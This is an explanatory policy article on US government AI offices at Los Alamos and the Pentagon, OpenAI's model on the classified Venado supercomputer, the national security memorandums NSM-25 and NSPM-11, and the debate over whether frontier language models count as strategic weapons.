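# Government national security AI offices and the debate over whether frontier language models are strategic weapons

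## National laboratories, defence AI offices and frontier models

In August 2025 a commercial AI model from OpenAI began running on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. Venado is on a classified network, which is approved for secret information and has no connection to the public internet. *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025), a release from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains and builds US nuclear weapons, listed studying ageing plutonium and guardrails against biological threats as examples of the intended work.

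Los Alamos has a National Security AI Office, and the Pentagon has a much larger Super Intelligence Office. Offices like these exist to bring language models into weapons research, intelligence and military planning. Over the same period, a debate has developed about whether the most capable models are strategic weapons and whether governments should treat them that way. Strategic weapons, such as nuclear missiles, threaten a whole country and not just the army in front of them.

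### Models, weights and access

A large language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every step the model computes a probability for each token that might follow, and the training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. Mathematically, training minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Developers then train the model further to answer questions, follow instructions and use software tools. They also train reasoning models such as o3 to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, which helps most in mathematics, programming and science.

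An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little or no human help. A chatbot can suggest simulation code, but an agent can also run it, use the error messages to correct mistakes and run it again. Los Alamos National Laboratory's web page *Super Intelligence* lists a project called ArtIMis that uses agents to automate research in roughly this way.

RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US military since the 1940s, defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development. Taken literally, this means that a model that qualifies once always qualifies. In ordinary use, "frontier" refers only to the most advanced current models, so o3, which was a frontier model when it reached Los Alamos, no longer is one. Anyone who drafts a rule for frontier models has to decide which meaning to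 use, because under the literal one the government could end up guarding systems that any competent company can match.

This training produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the training software adjusted. Anyone who has the weights, enough suitable hardware and fairly ordinary software can run the model. Most users never hold the weights. They type into a website, which sends the text to the company's data centre and returns the answer. The company can log the request, refuse it, replace the model overnight or close the account. An organisation that holds the weights can run the model on its own machines with no outside connection, train it further on its own data, and keep using it even if the company is no longer willing to provide it. For a nuclear weapons laboratory, the ability to run the model without an outside connection matters most, because what its staff ask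 is often as secret as the answers they get.

That explains the odd way OpenAI delivered the weights to Los Alamos. Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an article for Vox, reported that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases. The drawback of this independence is that a copy on a closed system doesn't improve until somebody delivers a better one.

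Weights are also worth stealing because a thief who copies them gets the result of a very expensive training run for almost nothing. The owner cannot recall the copy or switch it off. RAND warned that if models improved quickly, adequate protection would require investment to start immediately. Physical security, however, only protects against theft. Some developers deliberately publish their weights, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run these open-weight models. Others use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, which copies part of the other model's ability without access to its weights.

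### The name "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order covers official correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep their old wording, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The only consultation Stanciuc found on the choice of name was a poll of Trump's social-media followers, 65% of whom preferred it to "superior intelligence".

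Under the order, Super Intelligence means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. This covers both the most capable language model and a program that forecasts electricity demand. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the one in the statute. Dickey observed in *AI by any other name?* that the order itself left existing legal definitions unchanged.

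The name is a problem because "superintelligence" was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* a week before the order. Researchers and AI companies use the word for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. A stranger might reasonably suppose that a Super Intelligence Office has such an intellect, but it has only AI in the statute's broad sense.

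Usage remains mixed. Giella found both terms on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a language model at or near the real threshold. From here on, "AI" has its statutory meaning, "Super Intelligence" appears only in official names, and "superintelligence" keeps its older sense.

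### Why weapons laboratories own large computers

The US Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, which are research centres funded by the government. Contractors run nearly all of them; Triad National Security, for example, runs Los Alamos. Three of the laboratories work chiefly for the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, near San Francisco, design the nuclear explosive inside a warhead. Sandia, in Albuquerque, engineers most of the rest of the warhead, including the parts that arm and fire it. Los Alamos also makes plutonium pits, the cores of the weapons. The armed forces supply the missiles, bombers and submarines, but civilian agencies have overseen warhead design since the 1940s.

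The NNSA's three laboratories often work together. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes Aires Tide, an NNSA project in which the laboratories and a manufacturing plant in Kansas City are looking for new ways to design flight-test vehicles. Livermore runs simulations and uses AI to optimise the payload.

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between the Trinity explosion of 1945 and its last underground test in 1992. The plutonium, high explosives and plastics in its warheads change over the decades, and engineers sometimes have to replace a part with one made by a newer process. Because the laboratories could no longer detonate a weapon to check that it still worked, they developed stockpile stewardship, which relies largely on computer simulation to keep the weapons reliable.

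Scientists write programs that simulate the physics of a detonation, from the first burn of the high explosive to the nuclear reactions. They check these programs against measurements from the old tests. Then they put a flaw into the simulated weapon, such as a crack or an aged component, and run the detonation again to see whether the flaw matters. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that his colleagues can take a weapon, "give it the disease that we want" and blow it up a thousand different ways. Each run must track matter under extreme conditions over very short intervals, so the work needs some of the world's largest computers.

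Los Alamos was using computers long before nuclear testing ended in 1992. Its scientists used ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to study whether a thermonuclear weapon was feasible, and in 1976 the laboratory installed the Cray-1, then the fastest machine in the world. For most of that time, calculation supplemented testing. Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director of weapons, recalled that the computing of the 1980s was too primitive to replace new test data. Once testing ended, the laboratory had to use computing in place of new tests. Los Alamos now keeps six supercomputers in a single 44,000-square-foot room and replaces each after about three to five years.

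When language models became useful, the weapons laboratories already had the buildings, power supply and specialists, and they were used to buying new machines. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who once worked at Livermore, told Scientific American that nuclear weapons research and basic science had together given the Energy Department the right infrastructure for a large AI programme. The laboratories also hold the records of those thousand tests, which no AI company has. Some are so sensitive that Los Alamos stores them on magnetic tape, away from any accessible network.

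### Builders, users and testers

A defence ministry's AI office licenses or buys models, gets them onto military networks, writes rules for their use and persuades commanders and analysts to adopt them. Unlike a weapons laboratory, it designs no warheads and usually runs no physics experiments. A laboratory normally has time to catch a model's error by experiment or further calculation before it reaches a weapon, but a headquarters in the middle of an operation may have only minutes. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on that June's memorandum about AI in national security accordingly leaves responsibility with people, namely commanders, directors and agency heads.

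The UK's AI Security Institute is a civilian testing body whose researchers measure what a model can do and how it can fail. Such bodies neither build weapons nor deploy models to troops. The institute's researchers also have no adoption target to meet, which is a reason to give their findings some extra weight.

In the United States these roles overlap. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously) among the department's own tasks, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as the main concern. Los Alamos National Laboratory planned an experiment with OpenAI in 2024 to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with a model than with the other tools available. Earlier studies had used written questions, but in this one experts were to carry out and troubleshoot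 a harmless procedure at a laboratory bench, using a model that could handle images and speech as well as text.

*White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Armstrong Teasdale, reports that in June 2026 Trump directed the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. There are good reasons to keep the results secret, but some of the best evidence on whether models resemble weapons may then be held by departments that also want to use the models, and outsiders would be unable to check it.

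### Three claims about models and weapons

Arguments over whether models are strategic weapons tend to mix three claims, and people often offer evidence for one as though it settled another.

The most modest claim is that models are useful to armed forces and weapons scientists, and the test is whether the work gets done better or faster. By the NNSA's count in 2025, staff across the national laboratories were using OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, and Grider was surprised at how fast people came to depend on the one on Venado. However, heavy use is weak evidence of good results. Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, warns that a model that is wrong, incomplete or tuned mainly for speed may miss practical limits that facility workers understand, such as ageing equipment or emergency access. Even if the models do help, usefulness alone does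 not make them strategic weapons, any more than it does lorries or weather forecasts.

Models shift the balance between states only if they change the states' relative positions. If every major power gets similar models at about the same time, their armed forces may all improve without changing the balance. A shift therefore requires either a lasting lead or a country that uses similar models much better than its rivals. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* assumes there will be a shift. It says that America is in a race, and that whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the economic and security rewards. The same site promotes the export of American chips, models and standards to partners around the world. Promoting exports makes sense for infrastructure such as railways or electricity, but would be a very strange policy for warhead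 designs.

Even if frontier models are militarily useful or shift the balance of power, it does not follow that governments should own, guard and regulate them like weapons. Anyone who argues that they should has to show that a model in the wrong hands could do harm on the scale of a weapon, that a government can keep it out of those hands, and that the restrictions would not do more harm than they prevent. That argument could hold even for a model with no military use, since the model might still give a small group dangerous help with a pathogen. Owning, guarding and regulating are also separate measures; for example, governments already require private arms manufacturers to protect designs that the manufacturers own.

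Comparisons with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the atomic bomb, blur the question of whether AI is a weapon. When the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science at the national laboratories with AI, it called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". This compares the effort and leaves open whether the product is a weapon. Mike Lang, who directs the AI office at Los Alamos, thinks it is a mistake to describe AI as a weapon or its development as an arms race, Keating reported. But Lang likes how the Manhattan Project brought scientists from many disciplines together to pursue one goal.

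Some writers hold that frontier models are, or soon will be, so dangerous or decisive that governments should control them much as they control strategic weapons. Others reply that AI is a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, changes many sectors and brings its benefits through wide adoption, so weapon-style controls would lose most of the advantage. Still others argue that treating models as weapons adds to the danger by speeding up the race between states and hurrying unreliable systems into military and nuclear work.

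## What the offices do and why they were created

### The Los Alamos office

The National Security AI Office at Los Alamos National Laboratory coordinates AI work that other parts of the laboratory mostly carry out. Los Alamos probably created the office between October 2023 and January 2025. The *Laboratory Agenda* for fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023, lists AI as one of the laboratory's five targets for large discretionary investment, but its pages on AI don't mention an office. The office existed by 30 January 2025, when Los Alamos quoted its director, Jason Pruet, in the announcement that OpenAI's models would run on Venado.

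*Senior Director National Security Artificial Intelligence (NSAI)*, an undated job advertisement from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes the job of running the laboratory's office. The senior director reports to the deputy laboratory director for weapons, sets AI strategy for national security, and spends much of the time working with the Energy Department, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and companies. The duties include influencing national policy. A separate executive, perhaps a chief data officer, was to make sure the strategy was carried out.

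Charlie Nakhleh has been deputy director for weapons since April 2026 and oversees weapons programmes worth about $6 billion, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Charlie Nakhleh selected as deputy Laboratory director for Weapons* (2026). Most of the technical work on AI happens under other managers. Earl Lawrence, a statistician, leads the AI for Mission project (ArtIMis), which the laboratory described as a team of more than 100 data scientists. The project got its own building space in February 2026, according to the laboratory's *How the Artificial Intelligence Technology Lab at Los Alamos will spark innovation* (2026). The computational physics division has also formed a group for AI in nuclear deterrence and advertised for its leader in the laboratory's *AI for Nuclear Deterrence Group Leader*. The office can set a direction, find partners and pay for studies, but it doesn't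 appear to have authority over most of the people who build the models.

Its leaders came from nuclear weapons work. Pruet had run a computational nuclear physics group at Livermore and an intelligence branch that examined foreign weapons programmes, according to the Council on Competitiveness' *Dr. Jason Pruet*. If *Jason Pruet*, an Issuu profile published under his name, is correct, he was the office's founding director and joined OpenAI in 2025. By June 2026 Don Haynes was the senior director. According to OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026), he joined Los Alamos in 2003 to work on the simulations used to certify a refurbished submarine warhead, and later oversaw the laboratory's experiments in Nevada. Vox described Mike Lang as directing the office, but he may hold a separate post under Haynes.

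Los Alamos National Laboratory's plans for AI have grown quickly. In fiscal 2024 it planned to further train general models built by others on specialist data in two areas, with nuclear security, biology, materials and climate as candidates. Its *Lab Agenda* for fiscal 2026 describes plans for a system of agents. "Thinking" agents would propose hypotheses and weigh the evidence for them, and "action" agents would write code, run simulations and design experiments. Both could use a few of the laboratory's own models, built to predict how materials behave and to work backwards from a desired result to a design.

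In August 2026, Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed a national AI programme in a one-page fact sheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*. The laboratory seeks sustained investment, partly to build "frontier-class AI models for defense and research" using its experimental data, including weapons test data. It also wants to speed up weapons design and production, detect nuclear, biological and cyber threats, evaluate AI reliability, and obtain next-generation supercomputers.

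The fact sheet does not define "frontier-class." If it means matching the best general-purpose models, the test data can contribute little, because records of about a thousand explosions, though irreplaceable, are tiny beside the text from which frontier models get their general ability. The records would be far more useful for training an existing model further or for checking its predictions against actual test results. Any model trained on the records might reveal design information to anyone who obtained its weights, so the laboratory would have to guard it as closely as the records.

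### Pruet's case for public investment

*Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025), a March interview in the laboratory's own magazine, gives the fullest account of the thinking behind the office. Pruet said that five years earlier he had seen AI as one more useful tool. He now thought it would be broadly disruptive and that the government should invest on a scale he would once have opposed.

Pruet compares AI to the machines of the industrial revolution, which took over mechanical labour from people and animals. He argues that AI is now taking over cognitive labour such as coding, legal analysis and drafting. Because a country's economic and military strength depends on how much of that labour it can call on, he argues, AI matters strategically even if nobody puts it in a weapon. As evidence of the pace, he says that over two years researchers more or less ran out of tests on which people still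 beat AI. He concedes that nobody can predict what ten times more computing would bring.

Models improved as developers made them bigger, and the best ones soon needed machines that no university could afford. Venado has about 2,500 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI, while a typical university might have 50 or 100. Pruet compares this with physics after the Second World War. Los Alamos needed the universities, which could not build giant accelerators themselves, so the Atomic Energy Commission paid for facilities such as the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. He traces this arrangement to Vannevar Bush, the wartime science administrator who persuaded the government to support research permanently. Pruet thinks that support has been eroding and that public investment in AI computing would revive it.

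Pruet says that leaving companies to build AI while everyone else enjoys the results could produce "a very different country". He also compares AI with oil and food, which no state wants somebody else to control. But he accepts that industry is so far ahead, and spending so much, that partnership with it is "the only possible path".

The comparison with accelerators is the weakest part of this argument. No company was building a rival to Stanford's accelerator, so the government had to pay for one or go without. In AI, companies already build larger machines than the laboratories have, and will rent them out. There is still a case for public computing, because companies have little reason to let outsiders study their best models closely or to pay for research that earns nothing. But the government would be buying independence and access more than a machine that otherwise wouldn't exist, and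 it would be only partly independent as long as the best model on its computer comes from OpenAI.

Asked whether this was an international arms race, Pruet said that AI was increasingly likely to give some nations a strategic and perhaps decisive advantage. One of his examples was a colleague who reviewed papers from rural Chinese universities and had long found them hard to follow, until AI tools suddenly made them read beautifully. An American advantage, the dominance of English in science, had gone "overnight". (Better prose is not better physics, of course, but it does help good physics get read.)

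But Pruet also said he was "increasingly uncomfortable" with the arms-race frame. Many people he respected thought AI posed enormous risks to humanity, and he cited credible reports that China's leaders had come to agree and were trying to balance the risks against the advantages. He thought managing the risks might require new kinds of international agreement. The laboratory's 2026 fact sheet no longer includes that doubt and describes "a pivotal race to gain advantage".

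### Guarding against surprise

The office also funded a paper with a more alarming argument. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that the existing US defence programme cannot by itself keep the country safe. Defence planners buy submarines and missiles that will serve until late in the century, based on an estimate of how fast science will advance. If AI speeds science up, an adversary could find a way to counter a weapon before the Pentagon had finished building it.

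They support this by asking what an analyst in 2010 or 2015 would have forecast. Between 1994 and 2016, researchers' accuracy in predicting the hardest protein structures rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, they would not have matched AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation, a gain that faster hardware alone would not have delivered until 2045. The third example, nearly 400,000 new stable materials, is weaker because most of them have been predicted by computer but never made. Three successes chosen in hindsight cannot show how often such jumps happen, but they are enough to support the argument that straight-line forecasts can fail badly.

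The more original point concerns the cost of trying. Suppose that six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, produce one promising idea a year for breaking a code. That idea costs $1.44 million. Generous and colleagues estimate that agents can generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a few hundred dollars, or roughly 30 cents each. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of a success is *c*/*p*. Machines are therefore the cheaper route whenever

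*p*(machine) / *p*(human) > *c*(machine) / *c*(human),

which on these figures is about one in five million. An agent could be almost hopeless at each attempt and still be worth running.

This depends on two conditions. Answers must be easy to check, as they are for a code-breaking method but not for a warhead that nobody is allowed to test. The attempts must also differ from one another, because a thousand variations on the same bad idea are little better than one. Where both conditions hold, a country with enough computers could search for weapons technology on a large scale, and the paper argues that the United States cannot know what a rival might find unless it runs such a search itself. The paper proposes an "AI Factory for Defense Science" at the NNSA's laboratories, where many agents would look for threats and for defences against them.

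Almost any result would support the case for the factory. Finding something dangerous would prove the need for it, and if it found nothing, the laboratories could say they hadn't searched hard enough. The paper acknowledges that, as far as its authors knew, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough capable of undermining US military superiority. It also recommends closer partnerships with AI companies. It lists Pruet as a guest scientist at Los Alamos, and if the Issuu profile is right, he had joined an AI company by the end of that year.

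### The Pentagon's offices

The Pentagon set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to move AI from research projects into the armed services. In 2022 it merged the centre with its data and software teams to form the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). It reasoned that AI tools fail without usable data, and that one organisation should manage both. The CDAO could buy AI software for the whole department and run shared systems, but it did not command the troops who used them, and the Army, Navy and Air Force kept buying their own.

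In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). Its head, Cameron Stanley, announced that existing programmes and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) found that the redesigned website named only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes, while earlier versions had listed other officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who ran Maven, the military's main AI software for command and intelligence. An anonymous source told Vincent that Maven's director had left that role and that several other senior posts were empty.

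Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, told Vincent that reorganising was normal but that the person in charge of Maven "isn't a minor detail". Companies need to know whom to deal with, and Congress needs to know whom to question. The complaint is stronger because the administration's own policy for military AI relies on named people taking responsibility for it. The office may have been slow to update a website, but a spokesperson could still have named the person in charge.

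### Who tests the models

Testing developed partly outside the Pentagon's AI offices. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, opened an AI Security Center in 2023. The centre mainly helps defend AI systems against theft and attack. President Biden gave it a further task in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25.

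Under NSM-25 the centre had 120 days to develop fast, classified tests of how much a model could help with offensive hacking. The NNSA was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. It had to finish an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, test both the original and versions with further training, and send the president an assessment at least once a year. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, handled unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and was the companies' main point of contact.

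In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to bring together testers from several departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The taskforce could pool experts and run joint tests, but testing before release was voluntary, so it could not make a company hand over a model. It also could not block a release.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

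Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its policy has four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give national security staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay".
- Adaptation: agencies should adapt commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers. They may build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
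- Assurance: systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no company or adversary may be able to switch off or secretly alter one that the military depends on.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible for how their people use it.

The second pillar matters for Los Alamos because it makes a government-built model the exception. Weapons test data is a very strong reason for an exception, but it would not justify one for a general scientific model.

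Steerability, the third requirement, will be the hardest to meet. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which an agency can largely achieve with logs, limited permissions and an off switch. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" to pursue given objectives. Developers can train a model to behave well in tests, but they understand too little of its inner workings to guarantee the same behaviour elsewhere. Pruet made a similar point in 2025, when he cited a colleague's view that the first nation to explain AI models scientifically would gain a great strategic advantage.

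In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, disagree about how much changed. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, since both Biden's and Trump's memorandums press for faster adoption and keep humans responsible. He questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry the policy out. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, puts more weight on testing, which Biden had routed through a civilian standards body and Trump brought inside the national security agencies.

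The texts support Nguyen on testing. Unlike NSM-25, NSPM-11 was not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce, and it gives the AI Safety Institute and TRAINS no role. Instead, it assigns the job of writing standard test methods to the NSA, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence, whose own staff want to use the models. NSPM-11 also largely drops two other parts of NSM-25. Biden's memorandum made international rules for AI one of its three objectives and called the immigration of skilled AI workers a national security priority. Trump's memorandum instead asks for a strategy to address foreign AI threats with allies and a reserve of outside experts the government can call on.

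NSPM-11 set four tasks for completion within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. They were a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a governance policy for AI on national security systems, a classified annex and a computing roadmap. Seven more were due within 120 days, by 3 October:

- updated purchasing procedures
- partnerships with companies to protect their models, including against distillation
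- shared exchanges of data and models
- the reserve of experts
- a training curriculum
- a joint strategy on risk and security
- the standard test methods

Both deadlines have passed, but there is no confirmed public tally of which tasks the agencies have finished. Some will be hard for outsiders to check. The annex is secret, and the test methods need be published only "where appropriate", though a revised weapons directive would normally be public, as its predecessors were. A single meeting might be enough to meet the requirement for two of the 120-day tasks, the data and model exchanges and the reserve of experts, because agencies need only "initiate" that work.

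### Section 3117 and the bid for a national programme

Congress has meanwhile required the NNSA, from fiscal 2026 onwards, to spend its money for AI research, AI programmes and the associated computers only "to support the nuclear security missions of the Administration" (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*).

The section does not forbid a lasting national security AI programme elsewhere in the Energy Department or in another agency. It also allows the NNSA's laboratories to support such a programme, as long as the work doesn't interfere with their nuclear mission and a body outside the Energy Department pays the full cost, including buildings and electricity.

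The law complicates Los Alamos's plans but does not rule them out. A model trained on weapons test data to help design or certify warheads clearly serves a nuclear security mission, so the NNSA can fund it. Much of the rest of the proposed national initiative, such as general scientific research or defence against cyberattacks, would often need another sponsor. The laboratory's fiscal 2026 agenda included a goal of positioning itself for NNSA AI funding in areas such as "energy dominance", which seems especially hard to fit within the law. The Pentagon could pay Los Alamos to do the work. It is less clear whether another part of the Energy Department could, because the second qualification protects only support for bodies outside the department.

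That matters because the Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission. The White House told the Secretary of Energy to develop AI for national security through Genesis, and Haynes leads Los Alamos's part in it. Section 3117 doesn't stop the laboratory from taking part or advising others, but it does stop it from using its weapons budget to fund a general national AI programme. Congress had an obvious reason for this limit, since a broader programme would leave the NNSA with less money for warheads.

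### Britain, France and China

In the interview, Pruet named Britain, France and China among the countries that had been clear about wanting AI under their own control. They have organised the work differently.

Britain's Ministry of Defence set up a Defence AI Centre in 2022 to help the armed forces adopt AI, a role closer to that of the CDAO than to that of the Los Alamos office. The country's warhead designers work at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which belongs to the same ministry. The civilian AI Security Institute, under the science department, does the most prominent testing of frontier models. Britain has therefore kept its main testers further from military users than NSPM-11 does.

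France created a defence AI agency, known by its French initials AMIAD, in 2024. The agency develops its own tools and helps the armed forces use them. The ministry also ordered a classified supercomputer for military AI. Nuclear weapons remain with the military division of the Atomic Energy Commission, which has relied on simulation since France stopped testing in 1996. Of the three countries, France comes closest to Pruet's idea that a state should not let others control its AI, although its classified machine uses American chips.

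China has no well-documented public equivalent of the Los Alamos office. Its government published a national AI plan in July 2017 that called for closer links between civilian and military research. Generous and colleagues write that Chinese AI companies and the armed forces are already tightly integrated, and use this to argue for closer partnerships in the United States. Pruet attributed the plan to the defeat of the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie by DeepMind's AlphaGo program that May, but the plan appeared only about two months later, so officials had probably begun work on it before Ke lost. Pruet also said that China's leaders see AI as a general-purpose technology much like electricity, which is different from seeing it as a secret weapons programme.

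### Four motives

Officials give several reasons for these offices, and the reasons call for different things.

The simplest motive is that the laboratories want help with work they already do. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, told an audience at OpenAI in June 2026 that he thought of AI as "the natural extension of computing" and expected it to speed up research and design within five years. He added that the tools are most useful to people who already know what they are doing, and wondered how physicists would learn if AI could solve all their practice problems. This motive justifies buying good models and checking their output without assuming that AI is a weapon.

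Kim Budil, who directs Livermore, said the laboratories also study how others might misuse AI and what protections would be reasonable. To assess these threats, they need access to the most dangerous models available, including ones they would never use for their own work, and they must be willing to report that a threat is smaller than people feared.

Another reason for the offices is the fear of falling behind. At the same event, Budil said that Livermore was changing very fast and was "still too slow". Its staff buy smart machines and then remove the parts that communicate, for security, so they sometimes can't get the data off. Mason expects a small advantage to compound, because discoveries produce tools that make further discoveries easier. If one country's science grows two percentage points a year faster than another's, its relative lead is about 10% after five years and nearly 50%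 after twenty. But the lead compounds like this only if the gains stay in that country, and published research and exported technology both spread them. Even in Mason's account, much of the benefit comes from using AI widely across the economy, which a weapons laboratory can't do for the country.

The laboratories also have budgets to defend. The fiscal 2026 agenda called for demonstrated progress by June 2026 that "positions the Laboratory for NNSA AI funding", and the national fact sheet came out two months after that deadline. The fact sheet's listed contact is an adviser in the laboratory's government affairs office, with a Washington telephone number. Laskey's *At LANL AI Is The Future* reported that Mason expected the laboratory's funding to grow again after two flat years, though he attributed this to its overall mission, not to AI alone.

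An office can want money and still be sincere about its other reasons, since any organisation that believes in its work will ask for funds to do more of it. But its interest in money is a reason to treat some of its claims more carefully than others. Congress can check whether AI has shortened a design study by looking at the study. A warning about what an adversary's agents might discover is much harder for Congress to check, and the people best placed to judge it would often be the ones who run the programme it supports.

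## The computers and company agreements the offices depend on

To use a language model on secret data, a laboratory needs a computer inside its classified network and a model to run on it. Los Alamos can pay for the computer, as it has for decades, but it can't pay to train its own frontier model, because nearly all of that cost comes before the model is usable. A developer has to run tens of thousands of processors for months and also pay for failed experiments.

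Running a finished model is much cheaper than training one. OpenAI has never published the size of o3, but 16 processors per copy is a reasonable guess for a large model. At that size, a machine with 2,560 processors could run 160 copies, each answering many people at once. So the laboratories buy the hardware and get the model from a company that has already paid to train it.

### The OpenAI agreement

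OpenAI announced its agreement with the national laboratories on 30 January 2025, at a Washington meeting that included chief executive Sam Altman, members of Congress and representatives of the new Trump administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*. The company had not yet chosen a model, and its *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) specified only "o1 or another o-series model", which Microsoft was to help deploy. OpenAI had released o3 by the time the guarded briefcases reached Los Alamos in May, and the laboratory installed that model.

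Venado opened in April 2024 as a machine for open science, and researchers used it to study materials, disease and the electricity grid. Los Alamos always meant to move it to the secure network, according to the laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). Vox puts the move in August 2025, while the laboratory wrote on 28 August that it had happened "earlier this year". Both could be roughly right if the computer moved first and staff began using the model on the new network in August. The move cut off some unclassified projects, which is a large part of why Los Alamos is buying more machines.

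Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share Venado, and their staff type questions at their desks as they would with any chatbot. Mike Lang told Vox that he hoped AI could use the data "behind the fence" to improve weapons as well as check them. He wondered whether it could help develop a high explosive that wouldn't go off if dropped, one made without toxic chemicals, or parts that would be cheaper and safer to manufacture. He did not claim that the model had designed any of these. In 2026, a year into the partnership, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that the laboratories were using the models on Venado more.

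The laboratory holds a working copy of the weights but may not own them. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the laboratory's says whether Los Alamos may train the model further, keep it after the agreement ends or demand a newer one. A conditional licence seems most likely, since OpenAI makes money by selling access to models whose weights it keeps private.

OpenAI announced that it would support nuclear security work on the condition of "careful and selective review of use cases", with researchers who hold security clearances advising on safety. The company can't watch what people type on an isolated network, so any review depends on the laboratory bringing proposed uses to those researchers. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement who decides if they object.

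That gap matters more under NSPM-11, which bars suppliers from disabling a military system or preventing its use. OpenAI has no connection that would let it switch off the model on Venado, but it could still prevent some uses if the review is a veto and not just advice. The Pentagon and another supplier, Anthropic, have already fallen out over who sets the limits on use.

### Four machines

| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Purpose | Dates |
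|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips and 920 Grace CPU chips | AI and simulation on secret data | Opened 2024, classified since 2025 |
| El Capitan | Livermore | About 44,500 AMD MI300A chips | Simulating nuclear weapons | Dedicated January 2025 |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 2,300 separate Vera CPUs | Classified weapons simulation and AI | Due 2027 |
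| Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin chips | Unclassified science and AI | Due 2027 or 2028 |

All four computers combine two kinds of processor. A graphics processor (GPU) does the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, which is most of what a language model needs. A central processor (CPU) is better at work that branches and jumps around in memory, as many weapons simulations do. Agents need both because they write programs using a model that runs on GPUs, then often run the programs on CPUs. Los Alamos National Laboratory worked with Nvidia on the design of the new CPUs and says most of the market had neglected fast memory access for each processor core.

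El Capitan is a far larger computer than Venado, even though Venado's published speed is higher. Vox gives Venado's speed as about 10 exaflops, or 10 quintillion calculations a second, while El Capitan topped the world ranking in November 2024 with 1.7 exaflops. Venado's figure counts low-precision arithmetic, which is good enough for a language model. The ranking uses numbers with about 16 significant digits, which simulations of a detonation generally require, and by that measure Venado's speed is only about 0.1 exaflops.

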